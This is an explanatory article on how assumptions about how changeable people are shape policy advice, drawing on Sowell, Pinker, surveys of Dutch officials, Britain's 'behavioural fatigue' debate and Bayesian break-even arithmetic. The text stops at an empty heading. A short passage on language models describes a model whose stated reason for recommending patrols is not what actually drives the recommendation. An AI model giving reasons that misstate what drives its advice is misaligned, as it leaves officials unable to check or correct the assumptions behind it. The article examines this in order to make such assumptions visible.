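# Assumptions about how changeable people are in AI policy advice

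## What a malleability assumption is and how it enters policy advice

A malleability assumption is a belief about how much, by what means and for how long a policy can change people's behaviour. Advice about crime, health, saving or climate nearly always contains one, since most policies in these fields work by changing what people do. Human advisers have always made such assumptions, often without noticing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give the same sort of advice, which also depends on these assumptions.

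Suppose a mayor's office asks how the city should reduce street violence over the next five years on a fixed budget. One adviser recommends patrols on the few blocks where most of the shootings happen, better lighting, and quick, predictable penalties for carrying a gun. Another recommends finding the few hundred young men most likely to shoot someone and offering them cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that trains people to notice the habits of thought that get them into trouble. Both advisers want fewer people hurt, have read the same crime figures, and offer coherent plans, but they disagree about how changeable the men are. The first expects violent men to stay much as they are, so the city has to work around them. The second expects a few weeks of practice to change how a man handles an insult, and expects the change to last long enough to be worth paying for.

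Public argument about guns in the United States is similar. In *Rethinking Gun Violence*, an interview with Vital City, the University of Chicago economist Jens Ludwig describes surveys in which Americans right of centre tend to blame "incorrigibly bad people" and those left of centre tend to blame economic conditions. He told University of Chicago Magazine that people who hold the first view conclude that all anyone can do is threaten bigger punishments. Ludwig thinks that most shootings are arguments that turn deadly because someone has a gun, and that low-cost changes to such situations could prevent a surprisingly large share of them. On his account, a city can make progress without first reforming anyone's character or ending poverty.

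### Four questions inside one assumption

"People can change" is too coarse a claim to check against anything. It runs together four questions:

1. Can dispositions change? A disposition is a lasting tendency of a person, such as impulsiveness or honesty, as distinct from what the person does in a given situation.
2. Does behaviour respond to circumstances? People may act differently when rules, prices, defaults or surroundings change, even though their dispositions stay as they were.
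3. Does the change persist once the intervention ends?
4. Does it vary between people?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not require answering yes to the others, as retirement saving shows. Many American employers once left new staff to sign up for the company pension plan themselves. Some then switched the default and enrolled everyone who did not opt out. At one large corporation this raised participation among fairly new employees from 37 to 86 percent, according to Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*. Employees did not have to become more prudent. In a survey at another large employer, 68 percent of staff felt that they saved too little and 24 percent planned to save more soon, but only 3 percent did. Under automatic enrollment, the same inertia keeps people saving. The new default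 changed behaviour a great deal while dispositions, as far as anyone can tell, stayed the same.

Employees meet the enrolment default only once, on joining, so whether its effect persists has to be judged over the following years. Beshears and colleagues would have projected a long-run effect on saving of 2.2 percentage points of pay from the first year alone. Five years of data lowered the estimate to 1.8, because employees under the old system gradually caught up. Accounting for employer contributions that leavers forfeit under plan rules lowered it to 1.5, and accounting for the money people withdraw when they change jobs lowered it to 0.6. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024), the detailed study behind these figures, also reports that many employees opt out when the default raises their savings rate automatically each year. An adviser who correctly judged employees'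 initial response but didn't check whether it lasted would overstate the benefit more than threefold.

The same default raises saving among people who would otherwise have saved nothing, but it can lower saving among people who would have chosen a rate above the default if the form had made them choose. An average effect near zero might therefore mean that the default changed nobody's saving, or that it changed many people's saving in ways that cancelled out.

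### Trials, treatment effects and priors

Answering the four questions with evidence requires knowing what people would have done without the policy, which nobody can observe for a single person. Researchers address this problem with a randomised trial, in which they assign people by chance to the intervention or to a comparison group, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else. The difference between the groups' later outcomes estimates the treatment effect, which is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome compared with no intervention.

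One such trial, which bears directly on the mayor's question, followed 999 high-risk men in Liberia (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023, *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*). The men were assigned by lottery to receive eight weeks of low-cost therapy, 200 dollars in cash, both, or neither. After ten years, therapy alone had reduced antisocial behaviour such as robbery and drug selling by 0.2 standard deviations, a larger reduction than after one year.

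A standard deviation (SD) measures the normal spread of an outcome, and dividing effects by it lets researchers compare effects on robbery with effects on exam marks. If the outcome follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD means that the average treated man behaves better than about 58 percent of untreated men. The working-paper version, *Cognitive Behavior Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over 10 Years*, describes men who received therapy, with or without cash, as about half as likely as the comparison group to engage in various antisocial behaviours. This is compatible with an effect of only 0.2 SD, because halving a rare behaviour is a small effect in SD units. For example, if 10 percent of untreated men commit robberies, the SD of that yes-or-no outcome is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so a fall from 10 to 5 percent is about 0.17 SD.

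The working paper also reports that the effects were concentrated in the highest-risk men and far exceeded what experts had predicted, so the experts' malleability assumption was too pessimistic in this case. The Liberian figure will not transfer unchanged to Chicago or Glasgow. The result also doesn't settle whether the men's dispositions changed. A man who no longer robs people ten years on may have become less impulsive, or he may have drifted away from old friends into a steadier life that keeps him out of trouble. Because trials measure behaviour, they are much better at showing that it changed, for how long and in whom than at showing what changed inside the person.

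Advisers seldom have a ten-year trial from the city in question, so they rely on a prior, meaning what an adviser believes about a quantity before seeing the evidence in the case at hand. Two advisers with different priors can read the same study, make no mistakes, and still disagree. Suppose a small local trial puts the effect of therapy at 0.20 SD, with a standard error of 0.10. The sceptic's prior centres on 0.05 and the optimist's on 0.20, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, weights each number by one over its uncertainty squared, so the prior gets a weight of 400 and the trial a weight of 100. The sceptic ends at (400 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.20) / 500 = 0.08, and the optimist stays at 0.20. The optimist's estimate is two and a half times the sceptic's, a difference easily large enough to change a spending decision.

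### Sowell's two visions

Political writers argued about these matters for centuries under the name of human nature. The American economist Thomas Sowell sorted much of that argument into two "visions" in his book *A Conflict of Visions*. *Visions of Man* (1987), an excerpt published in the magazine Reason, presents the core of his scheme.

People who hold the constrained vision take human selfishness and ignorance as given and look for institutions that get the best out of people despite them. Sowell's model is Adam Smith, who in 1759 imagined a humane European who would lose sleep over the coming loss of his little finger but sleep soundly through the destruction of China. Smith relied on honour, moral principle and, later, the market to give this man reasons to behave well, rather than trying to change his nature. The main proponent of the unconstrained vision is the English philosopher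 William Godwin, who argued in 1793 that selfishness comes from circumstances, not from a permanent law of human nature, and that people could learn to act directly for the good of others. Godwin thought that rewards and punishments got in the way because they trained people to keep asking what they would gain.

The two visions differ on incentives as well as on dispositions, so a policy adviser would be misled by reading them as the low and high ends of a malleability scale. Smith doubts that dispositions can change, but he expects behaviour to respond strongly to incentives, so a follower of Smith may forecast a very large effect from a fine or a tax. Godwin has high hopes for changing dispositions and distrusts incentives. They presumably also differ on persistence, since Smith's incentives have to stay in place, whereas a reformed character should need no upkeep. Neither says much about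 variation between people, because both write about "man" in general, while the mayor is asking about a few hundred particular men. A thorough pessimist, who thinks that neither therapy nor penalties do much, would be placed next to Smith at the constrained end of the scale despite disagreeing with him about nearly every policy.

Sowell granted that real thinkers lie along a continuum, "perhaps even a multidimensional continuum", and that John Stuart Mill and Karl Marx fit neither category. He kept the two categories because they were convenient and because he thought they marked a real divide. That is a reasonable simplification for a history of ideas, but it loses too much detail for checking a piece of advice. The visions also include a belief about how much experts can know, which bears more on who should design a policy than on how people will respond to it.

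### The blank slate dispute

In *The Blank Slate, the Noble Savage, and the Ghost in the Machine*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (1999) argues from biology against the doctrine that the mind is infinitely plastic and takes all its structure from upbringing and society. He quotes the behaviourist John B. Watson, who claimed that he could take any healthy infant at random and train it for any profession. In *The Blank Slate*, Pinker (2006) objects mainly that "blank slates don't do anything", because learning itself needs inborn machinery. He also cites studies of twins and adopted children, in which genetic differences are associated with around half of the variation in personality and intelligence.

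None of this shows that behaviour is hard to change, and Pinker does not say it does. He points out that most people admit to imagining, at least occasionally, killing someone they dislike, but very few do it. One part of the mind restrains another, an idea he later used to explain why violence has declined. In an interview with Edge, he acknowledged that inborn faculties are compatible with social progress as long as they "can respond to inputs".

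In "Meet the Flintstones", a review of Pinker's book in *The New Republic*, the philosopher Simon Blackburn objects that Locke, the supposed father of the blank slate, denied inborn ideas but never inborn capacities and limits. More usefully, he argues that heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes, has little or nothing to do with malleability. Simple algebra supports him. If a person's behaviour is G + E, a genetic part plus an environmental part, and a policy adds the same amount c for everyone, the average moves by c but the differences between people, and so the heritability, stay the same. Heritability can also change when the culture does. Blackburn cites Swedish twin research in which heritability estimates for women's regular tobacco use ranged from zero to 60 percent across three age groups, presumably because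 attitudes to women smoking had shifted. He also gives the example of cholera, which clean water prevents even though human genes make people susceptible to it.

Blackburn and Pinker agree more about whether behaviour can change than the tone of the review suggests, but they disagree about how it changes. Both accept that today's peaceful Scandinavians descend from Vikings. Blackburn thinks culture gave the descendants a different psychology, while Pinker would say the same faculties now run at different settings. This is a dispute about the first question against the second, and it matters in practice because a changed psychology might outlast the policy that produced it, while a response to circumstances might not.

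### A factual belief and a political value

Sowell held that his two camps differ in their empirical assumptions rather than in any moral "value premise". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books replied in 1988 that this misdescribes politics. John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, two leading liberal philosophers, accept that people have limited concern for one another, as the constrained vision requires, and still reject the conservative conclusions. They differ from conservatives in their view of what a society owes its members.

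The reviewer's argument is stronger, and it helps define a malleability assumption. If people can share a view of human nature and differ in politics, the two are separate. The mayor's two advisers show the reverse, since they share an aim but disagree about what works. A third pair might agree that doubling sentences would cut shootings by 5 percent but disagree about whether it would be just. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what experimental result would change an adviser's recommendation. An adviser who would change it on learning that therapy has no effect was relying on a factual assumption, while one who would keep it whatever the trial found is defending a value or being stubborn.

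Separating an estimate of how changeable people are from a political leaning takes some care, because the two tend to occur together, as Ludwig's surveys of left and right suggest. A user may mistake a low estimate for conservative bias, or a political leaning for an estimate.

### How the assumption hides in a model's answer

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. It produces paragraphs by repeatedly picking one and adding it to the text. Developers first train the program on an enormous body of writing, which results in a base model that only continues text. Given the mayor's question, a base model may continue it as a newspaper column, an exam paper or a police union's leaflet, and the assumption about people will vary with the kind of document. Developers then train the model further, using examples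 of good answers and ratings of its own answers, until it responds as a helpful assistant would. The public uses this post-trained model. Its answers tend to have a fairly consistent voice, and they may carry a consistent assumption about human behaviour that nobody deliberately chose.

The terms "assumption" and "prior" are partly shorthand when applied to a model. They mean that the model's advice makes sense only if treatment effects lie within a certain range, much as a builder's choice of beam makes sense only for certain loads. The model need not believe anything in the way a person does.

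*Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, finds that officials increasingly use models to pull evidence together and suggest an intervention. It describes Redbox, a government tool that had more than 1,000 users in two departments at the time. Ministers and senior officials normally question the person who wrote a recommendation, which brings the trade-offs into the open. The paper warns that an official who starts from a model's draft without questioning it may build in assumptions that conflict with the minister's views. This warning concerns political principles, but a belief about how far people can change can enter a draft in the same way.

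A malleability assumption can be hidden because it is unstated, as when an answer recommends patrols without mentioning that the recommendation assumes therapy would do little. It can also be stated but go unnoticed by the user, perhaps because it appears in a subordinate clause on the second page, or because the user shares the belief and reads it as common sense. An experienced criminologist, however, may notice an assumption even when the answer leaves it out.

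The assumption behind a recommendation can also differ from the reason the model gives. Suppose the model recommends patrols because therapy costs too much. The mayor's office asks again with the price of therapy cut by 90%, and the model still recommends patrols but gives a new reason. Cost probably didn't determine the recommendation. A low expectation of what therapy can do would explain both answers, and so might a habit of recommending patrols. The mayor can't tell which it is by reading the stated reasons more closely.

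## What the assumption does in human policy makers

Researchers have at least twice asked Dutch public officials how changeable they think people are and compared the answers with the policies those officials prefer. The relationship ran in opposite directions in the two studies, from 2020 and 2024.

### Two surveys of Dutch officials

The first survey took place in Rotterdam in May and June 2020, just after the first wave of Covid-19. Researchers at Erasmus University Rotterdam invited 2,928 city officials, from policy advisers to project managers, and 717 gave usable answers. The officials rated three statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree): that a person's behaviour "can't be changed very much", that "you cannot really change the important behaviours", and that everyone behaves in a personal way that others can do little about. A high score means that an official sees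 behaviour as fixed. The average was 2.6, slightly on the changeable side of the midpoint.

The officials also rated whether the government should "mainly use" each of three instruments against the virus: information (such as campaigns), behavioural instruments (such as a changed default) and enforcement (such as fines). The researchers expected officials who saw behaviour as fixed to want more enforcement, which depends less on people's cooperation, and less of the other two. As expected, support for enforcement rose by 0.31 points for each extra point of belief in fixed behaviour. But support for information also rose, by 0.27 points, and support for behavioural instruments barely changed (0.02). The two clear relationships were weak, with belief in fixed behaviour accounting for about 3 percent of the differences between officials in their support for enforcement and about 2 percent for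 information.

*Assumptions about behaviour influence the policy preferences of public officials* (Dewies, de-Wit and Reisch, 2025) surveyed 1,015 officials from across the Dutch public sector, including ministries, the police, courts and water boards, using the same three statements. The Dutch government now requires a behavioural audit when it develops policy, and 86 percent of these officials considered assumptions about people's behaviour at least somewhat relevant to their work. Unlike the Rotterdam study, this one subtracted each answer from 6, so a higher score means that the official sees behaviour as more changeable. An official who answers 2, 3 and 1 would score 2 in Rotterdam and 4 here.

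Dewies and colleagues measured support for government intervention with six statements about government in general, for example that it should "stop telling people how to live their lives". Each extra point of belief that behaviour can change was associated with 0.09 points more support. This is the opposite of the earlier result from Rotterdam, where officials who thought people hard to change wanted the government to do more.

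The three statements in both surveys don't separate the four questions inside a malleability assumption, so an official who expects a great deal from fines and nothing from therapy has no obvious way to answer. The statements would have the same limitation if someone gave them to a language model.

### Why pessimism about people can point either way

Both reactions can be sensible. When a goal can't be abandoned, a low estimate of how far people will change is a reason to push harder. Suppose a city has to cut some harmful behaviour by 40 percent. An official who thinks a month of patrols cuts it by 8 percentage points will ask for five months, and one who thinks a month cuts it by only 4 points will ask for ten.

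Now suppose the goal is optional, a month of patrols costs 100,000 euros, and the city values each percentage point at 20,000 euros. The optimist thinks a month is worth 160,000 euros and buys it, while the pessimist thinks it is worth 80,000 and does not.

Covid-19 in the spring of 2020 was much closer to the first case. Officials could hardly give up on infection control because they thought the public was too stubborn. The 2024 survey asked whether the government should protect people from themselves, which is closer to the second case. The emergency therefore explains the reversal fairly well, but neither survey tested this explanation. A direct test would ask the same officials about both an emergency and an optional programme.

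The surveys also measured different outcomes. The Rotterdam officials judged particular instruments against one virus, while the later survey measured a general attitude close to political ideology. Someone can dislike government interference and still want fines during an epidemic. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dewies and colleagues also asked about concrete proposals on food, sustainability and finance. Officials who saw behaviour as changeable were more supportive of both bans and monitoring (by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale) and enabling measures such as information (by 0.17).

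Politics could also explain the results, since the Rotterdam survey did not ask about it. Right-leaning officials may be more inclined both to see people as fixed and to like fines, which would produce the result for enforcement. It is less clear why they would also like information campaigns. In the later survey, adjusting for politics weakened the positive relationship but did not make it negative.

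Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. In Rotterdam, agreement counted both as a belief in fixed behaviour and as support for an instrument, so this habit alone would make the two go together. But it should also have raised support for behavioural instruments there, and it didn't. The later survey mostly cancels the habit out, because three of its six statements about government were for intervention and three were against.

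Officials in the two surveys did not match the instrument very closely to their view of people. In Rotterdam, those who wanted the government to rely mainly on information also tended to want it to rely mainly on enforcement, although it can't do both. In *Public managers' trust in citizens and their preferences for behavioral policy instruments*, Migchelbrink and Raymaekers (2022) forced a choice by asking senior local managers in Flanders to rank five instruments for each of three policy aims. The managers' trust in citizens had no significant effect on the rankings. Trusting citizens is different from believing they can change, since a manager may think citizens are honest but set in their ways. Still, the Dutch surveys may have measured a general desire for government action more than a preference for one instrument over another.

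The toughness of advice is an unreliable guide to what the adviser assumes about how changeable people are. An adviser who tells the mayor's office to triple its patrols may think that violent men can't change, that they respond very well to patrols, or that the city has to meet a target it promised.

### What remains after adjusting for politics

Dewies and colleagues added other characteristics of the officials to their analysis in stages. Each row below keeps the adjustments in the rows above it. All four rows include beliefs about how cooperative people are and how satisfied they are with their self-control.

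| Added to the analysis | Effect of believing behaviour is changeable | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing further | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Political orientation, political interest, trust in others | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Beliefs about one's own behaviour | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Education, age, years of service, supervisory role | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Most of the fall comes when the political variables are added. Political orientation had a coefficient of about −0.29 and was the strongest predictor at every stage after that. In the last two rows, the remaining 0.05 is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This doesn't show that the effect is zero, because a standard error of 0.04 is consistent with anything from about −0.03 to 0.13, which includes the original estimate. The effect is hard to estimate partly because officials' beliefs about other people's changeability correlate at 0.72 with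 beliefs about their own, so their effects are hard to separate.

Whether 0.09 or 0.05 is the better figure depends on what causes what. If an official's politics shape both their view of people and their view of government, adjusting for politics removes a distortion. But officials may have moved to the left partly because they think people can change, in which case the adjustment also removes some of that belief's real influence. Officials could also adopt whatever view of people suits the policies they already like. A cross-sectional survey, which questions everyone at a single point in time, can't distinguish between these possibilities. The word "influence" in the paper's title is therefore stronger than the survey supports, as the paper more or less concedes in discussing its limits.

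### "People" and "you"

A correlation of 0.72 means that officials who think others changeable tend to think the same of themselves, but they may still see themselves as harder to influence. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people think outside influences affect others more than themselves, a pattern called the third-person effect.

*Public policy for thee, but not for me* (Cornwell and Krantz, 2014) tested whether this affects support for policy. In the study, 85 Americans read four proposals, each with a short theory of why it would work. For a fuel tax, half read that when people have to pay more for gasoline, they will drive less. The other half read that when you have to pay more, you will drive less. Both versions were meant to cover the general public, but support was higher for the one about "people".

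In a second experiment, with 296 participants and sixteen proposals, the gap was 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.77. The "people" version also scored 0.42 points higher than a version with no justification, while the "you" version scored no higher than the version with no justification. The wording changed how likely participants thought the policy was to achieve its goal, but not how much they worried about unintended consequences. Cornwell and Krantz conclude that participants doubted the policy would work when they pictured themselves as its target.

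They also acknowledge another possible explanation, that "you" makes readers think of how a policy will burden them, while "people" makes them think of its benefit to society. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and officials may be less sensitive to a pronoun. Still, the fuel tax depends on the same assumption about drivers in both versions, and readers found it more believable when it was about other people. An adviser can therefore make a policy look more effective by writing "people" instead of "you", without adding any evidence.

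### Officials who saw a result

In their 2024 survey, Dewies and colleagues tried to change Dutch officials' beliefs. They randomly assigned each official to one of three topics. The 315 in the malleability group read about a study in which a Dutch shop had moved its healthy snacks, and guessed how much this had changed customers' behaviour. Later they learned the real result, summarised it in a sentence of their own, and again rated the three statements about changeable behaviour.

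Most officials had overestimated the effect, and those who had then rated behaviour in general as less changeable than before. The size of the guess was only weakly related to the size of the revision (a rank correlation of −0.10). Because the real effect was so small, hardly anyone could guess too low, and the experiment can't show whether officials would revise upwards after a surprisingly large effect. No group rated the statements twice without seeing the snack result, so the experiment also can't show how much ratings drift on a second attempt.

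The other two groups also revised their views mainly in one direction. In the group on cooperation, officials who had underestimated how many people return a lost wallet (71 in 100) thought better of the public afterwards, but those who had overestimated it showed little sign of thinking worse. Dewies and colleagues suggest that officials may be reluctant to adopt a negative view of the people they serve.

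Officials' willingness to respond to evidence is encouraging, but they may have revised their view of how changeable people are too broadly. Moving snacks tests whether shoppers respond to a small change in their surroundings. It provides almost no evidence about whether people's dispositions can change, or about what a higher price would do. An official who hears that one weak intervention had a weak effect and concludes that people are stubborn is mistaking a limit of the intervention for a trait of the public.

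### Behavioural fatigue in Britain

In March 2020, with infections rising fast, the British government had to decide when to tell people to stay at home. One argument for waiting assumed that people would obey strict rules only for a limited time, so imposing them early would use up people's patience before the epidemic peaked. *Behavioral Fatigue* (Harvey, 2020) traces how this argument became public. On 9 March Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, said that if the government went too early "people will understandably get fatigued". Three days later Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, made much the same argument.

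The evidence for it was weak. Minutes of the government's scientific advisory group for 13 March state that people find quarantine harder to comply with the longer it lasts, and add that "the evidence is not strong but the effect is intuitive." For social distancing, the policy under discussion, the minutes cite only experience. By 16 March, 681 behavioural scientists, including Harvey, had signed an open letter asking the government to publish its evidence or reconsider. By Harvey's account, the government published nothing in reply. It advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March.

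Harvey reviewed the research that might have supported the idea. During the 2009 flu pandemic, Hong Kong residents kept less distance from one another as the months passed, but they had also become less worried about infection, which could explain the change without any fatigue. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, some Canadians stayed in quarantine beyond their release date, and others kept avoiding crowds. People start to ignore evacuation orders after several false alarms, but people in lockdown have more reason to persist, because staying at home slows an epidemic, while leaving home does not stop a hurricane.

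Harvey concludes that the evidence was too weak to constrain policy, which seems right. But he also writes that behavioural fatigue "is not a real phenomenon", which doesn't follow from a shortage of evidence and depends on a narrow definition. He reserves the term for something like muscle fatigue, which builds up with use and fades with rest, and excludes people who stop complying because they are irritated or miss their friends. Those people matter just as much to a government choosing a start date. It needed to estimate how quickly compliance would fall, for whatever reason, and whether a later start would preserve it.

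Other specialists were divided. Robert West, a member of the group that advised the government on behaviour, said the concept did not exist in behavioural science (Wood, 2020, *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*). An opinion column in The Irish Times defended the advice as resting on theory, modelling, past epidemics and extensive polling, and attributed the disagreement to behavioural science being more like sociology than physics. The Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a unit inside the British government, takes a middle position. It accepts that some effortful behaviour fades, but notes that other behaviour becomes habit, and argues that the evidence available in early 2020 suggested compliance would be high and lasting. The Team has a reputation to protect, because press reports had named its head as the source of the idea.

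Nobody has accepted responsibility for the idea of behavioural fatigue. According to Harvey, the advisory groups and the Behavioural Insights Team all denied introducing it, while an unnamed official attributed it to Whitty's experience of patients who don't finish their prescriptions. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, later testified that both Whitty and Vallance had repeatedly warned him of it. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the report of the official inquiry she chairs, Hallett (2025) cites it as an example of advice for which a fragmented system left nobody accountable.

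The size of the assumption's effect is harder to establish. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and modelling indicates that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The summary attributes the delay to a lack of urgency and doesn't attribute any of those deaths to behavioural fatigue. The government also had other reasons to wait, including its initial plan to slow the virus rather than stop it. Harvey raises the possibility that ministers had already decided to wait for other reasons and cited fatigue because it was more presentable, though he accepts that the published research can't settle this.

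At the press conference where he warned of fatigue, Whitty called the findings of behavioural science "probably common sense to everybody in this audience". The Behavioural Insights Team considers this remark revealing, because everyone has a lifetime's experience of people and so feels able to predict them. The same audience would have seen a claim about how the virus spread as a technical matter that needed data.

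## Putting the assumption into numbers and finding when it decides the advice

Claims such as "therapy works" and "violent men don't change", like the warning about fatigue, are hard to weigh against the downsides of acting on them until an adviser expresses them as numbers. Sometimes the advice is the same for every number that anyone seriously believes, and the adviser can then give it without first settling how changeable people are.

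### From a recommendation to a chain

The advice to fund the programme depends on five quantities: how many people the programme reaches, how much it changes their behaviour (the treatment effect), how long the change lasts (persistence), what the change is worth, and what the programme costs. The adviser multiplies the first four and subtracts the fifth.

In an invented example, a city could offer therapy to 1,000 people at high risk of violence, at a total cost of $2 million. Without the programme, it expects 200 violent incidents a year from this group. It values each incident averted at $100,000 and assumes, for now, that any effect lasts exactly one year. The programme's net value is 200 × effect × $100,000 − $2,000,000, where "effect" is the fraction of incidents prevented.

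Officials seem to find it hard to do this kind of multiplication in their heads. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked US officials the most they would pay for hypothetical programmes that differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted and whether they changed a final outcome or only an intermediate one. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, 192 federal employees from 22 agencies took part. Their valuations had an elasticity of 0.33 with respect to impact, so doubling a programme's impact raised what they would pay by only about 26 percent.

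Some of this insensitivity may reflect what officials want, since launching a programme can have political value however many people it helps. But Toma and Bell gave some officials a calculator that restated the total cost as a yearly cost per person affected. It used only figures the officials already had, and it raised the elasticity to 0.53, so much of the insensitivity probably came from the difficulty of the arithmetic.

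### The break-even effect

The break-even effect is the smallest treatment effect at which an intervention is worth its cost. To find it, set the net value to zero and solve for the effect. With N people, b incidents per person per year, T years of full effect, a value V per incident averted and a cost C:

break-even effect = C / (N × b × T × V)

In the invented city this is 2,000,000 / (1,000 × 0.2 × 1 × 100,000) = 0.10, or a 10 percent reduction in violence. The city can calculate this figure before anyone has a view on how changeable violent people are. Its advisers then only have to judge whether the programme will cut violence by more or less than 10 percent.

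Regulators use the same method when they can't predict a benefit. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) describes a 2015 rule that required American food facilities to take preventive measures against contamination. The Food and Drug Administration didn't know how much illness the rule would prevent, so it worked out how much the rule would have to prevent to justify the cost of compliance.

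In a similar example from medicine, *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) reports interviews with ten specialists about neutron therapy for pelvic cancer. On average, the specialists wanted one-year survival to rise from 50 to 61.5 percent before they would recommend it as routine treatment. Spiegelhalter and colleagues prefer a range to a single threshold, because for some results neither choice is clearly better. The city could also use a range. If an averted incident is worth from $80,000 to $125,000, the break-even effect ranges from 12.5 percent down to 8 percent.

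They also warn that doctors often confuse the benefit they demand with the benefit they expect. An adviser who says "I'd want to see at least 10 percent" is stating the benefit they demand without saying how much they expect.

### Combining a belief with a study

Suppose the city finds one study of a similar programme, which reports a 25 percent reduction in violence with a standard error of 15 percentage points. The estimate is well above break-even, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 4 percent increase to a 54 percent reduction.

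How far this should move an adviser depends on the adviser's prior. If the prior is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and the study gives an estimate x with standard error e, Bayes' rule gives:

updated estimate = m + w × (x − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

The weight w is how far the adviser should move from the prior estimate toward the study's estimate, as a fraction of the gap between them. It ranges from 0 to 1, and is higher when the study is more precise or the adviser is less sure of the prior.

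A sceptic expects no effect, with a standard deviation of 5 points, while an optimist expects a 20 percent reduction, with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows what each would expect after seeing this study, and what they would expect if its standard error were 3 points instead of 15.

| | Prior mean (SD) | Weight on the weak study | Updated estimate | Weight on the strong study | Updated estimate |
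|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sceptic | 0% (5) | 0.10 | 2.5% | 0.74 | 18.4% |
| Optimist | 20% (10) | 0.31 | 21.5% | 0.92 | 24.6% |

After the weak study, the sceptic expects the $2 million programme to produce $0.5 million of benefits and rejects it. The optimist expects $4.3 million and funds it. The sceptic thinks there is a 94 percent chance that the true effect is too small for the programme to break even, while the optimist thinks there is a 92 percent chance that it is large enough. After the strong study, both would fund the programme.

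An adviser who acts on the raw estimate without using a prior would fund the programme in either case. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) compares these two ways of deciding for programmes that aim to raise consumption. Under the rule that uses a prior, the government goes ahead if the updated estimate of welfare, after deducting administrative costs, is zero or more.

### Where a prior's numbers come from

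Spiegelhalter and colleagues point out that a prior is equivalent to the result of an imaginary earlier trial. The standard deviation of the sceptic's prior is a third of the weak study's standard error, so the sceptic is reasoning as though a study nine times as large had already found no effect. A reader could fairly ask what real evidence would justify that much certainty. According to *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a British review of statistical methods for assessing health treatments, nobody should take a prior seriously unless the evidence behind it is stated explicitly.

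The best basis for putting the assumption into numbers is usually a set of earlier studies. *Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments* (You, 2026) treats the true effect in each study as a draw from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the published results. If similar programmes had similar effects in many cities, the distribution is narrow, and an adviser can be fairly sure of the effect in the next city. If the effects differed widely, the earlier studies provide little guidance.

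Without such a record, the prior may have to come from a forecast. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) proposes using language models' forecasts to inform priors. The models gave a mean and a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. On a bell curve that range is 2.56 standard deviations wide, so dividing its width by 2.56 gives the standard deviation. This would be too large for a prior, because Vivalt asked the models to allow for the study's noise as well as uncertainty about the true effect. Suppose a model's range is a reduction of 0 to 40 percent for a study with a standard error of 12 points. The total standard deviation is 15.6, and removing the noise leaves √(15.6² − 12²), or about 10. Centred on 20 percent, this forecast would match the optimist's prior.

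### When the prior decides

The prior decides the advice when the break-even effect lies between the updated estimates of advisers who started with different but credible priors. This mostly happens when evidence is weak, because the estimates then stay far apart. After the weak study, the sceptic and the optimist disagree about funding the programme if it costs between $0.5 million and $4.3 million. They would both fund it below that range and refuse above it. After the strong study, they disagree only if it costs between $3.7 million and $4.9 million.

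Better evidence narrows the range but also moves it. If the programme costs $4.5 million, it breaks even at 22.5 percent. Both advisers would reject it after the weak study, but after the strong one the optimist would fund it and the sceptic would still refuse. A precise study can therefore start a disagreement, although they would be arguing about a few percentage points.

The neutron therapy trial is an example of break-even lying outside the range. Before seeing any results, the specialists as a group gave a 26 percent chance that the benefit would be large enough to justify the treatment. By the interim analysis, 59 patients had died, and the death rate was higher with neutrons. Starting from the specialists' expectations, the updated chance of a worthwhile benefit was 0.4 percent. Starting from earlier trials, which had gone badly for neutrons, it was even lower. The trial stopped admitting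 patients, and nobody had to settle which prior was right because both led to the same decision.

Deciding which beliefs count as credible takes judgement, since experts can differ widely. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also asked nine clinicians about a new radiotherapy schedule, and two of them gave ranges of possible benefit that didn't overlap. For a standard sceptic, Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest a prior centred on zero that allows a 5 percent chance of an effect as large as the one the trial was designed to detect. If the invented study was designed to detect a 20 percent reduction, this sceptic's prior has a standard deviation of about 12 points, and the sceptic ends at 9.9 percent, almost exactly break-even. The city's sceptic rejects the programme so firmly because they are very sure of their low expectation, which would not have been enough on its own.

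Real officials don't follow the formula. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, recorded the beliefs of people at development-bank workshops before and after showing them study results. Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. All groups updated more on good news than on bad and gave too little weight to confidence intervals. If the city's sceptic read the weak study as though its standard error were 6 points, the updated estimate would be 10.2 percent and the sceptic would fund the programme by mistake. People responded more to a study's precision when they were given the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval, and anyone who writes briefings can easily make that change.

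### Running the calculation backwards

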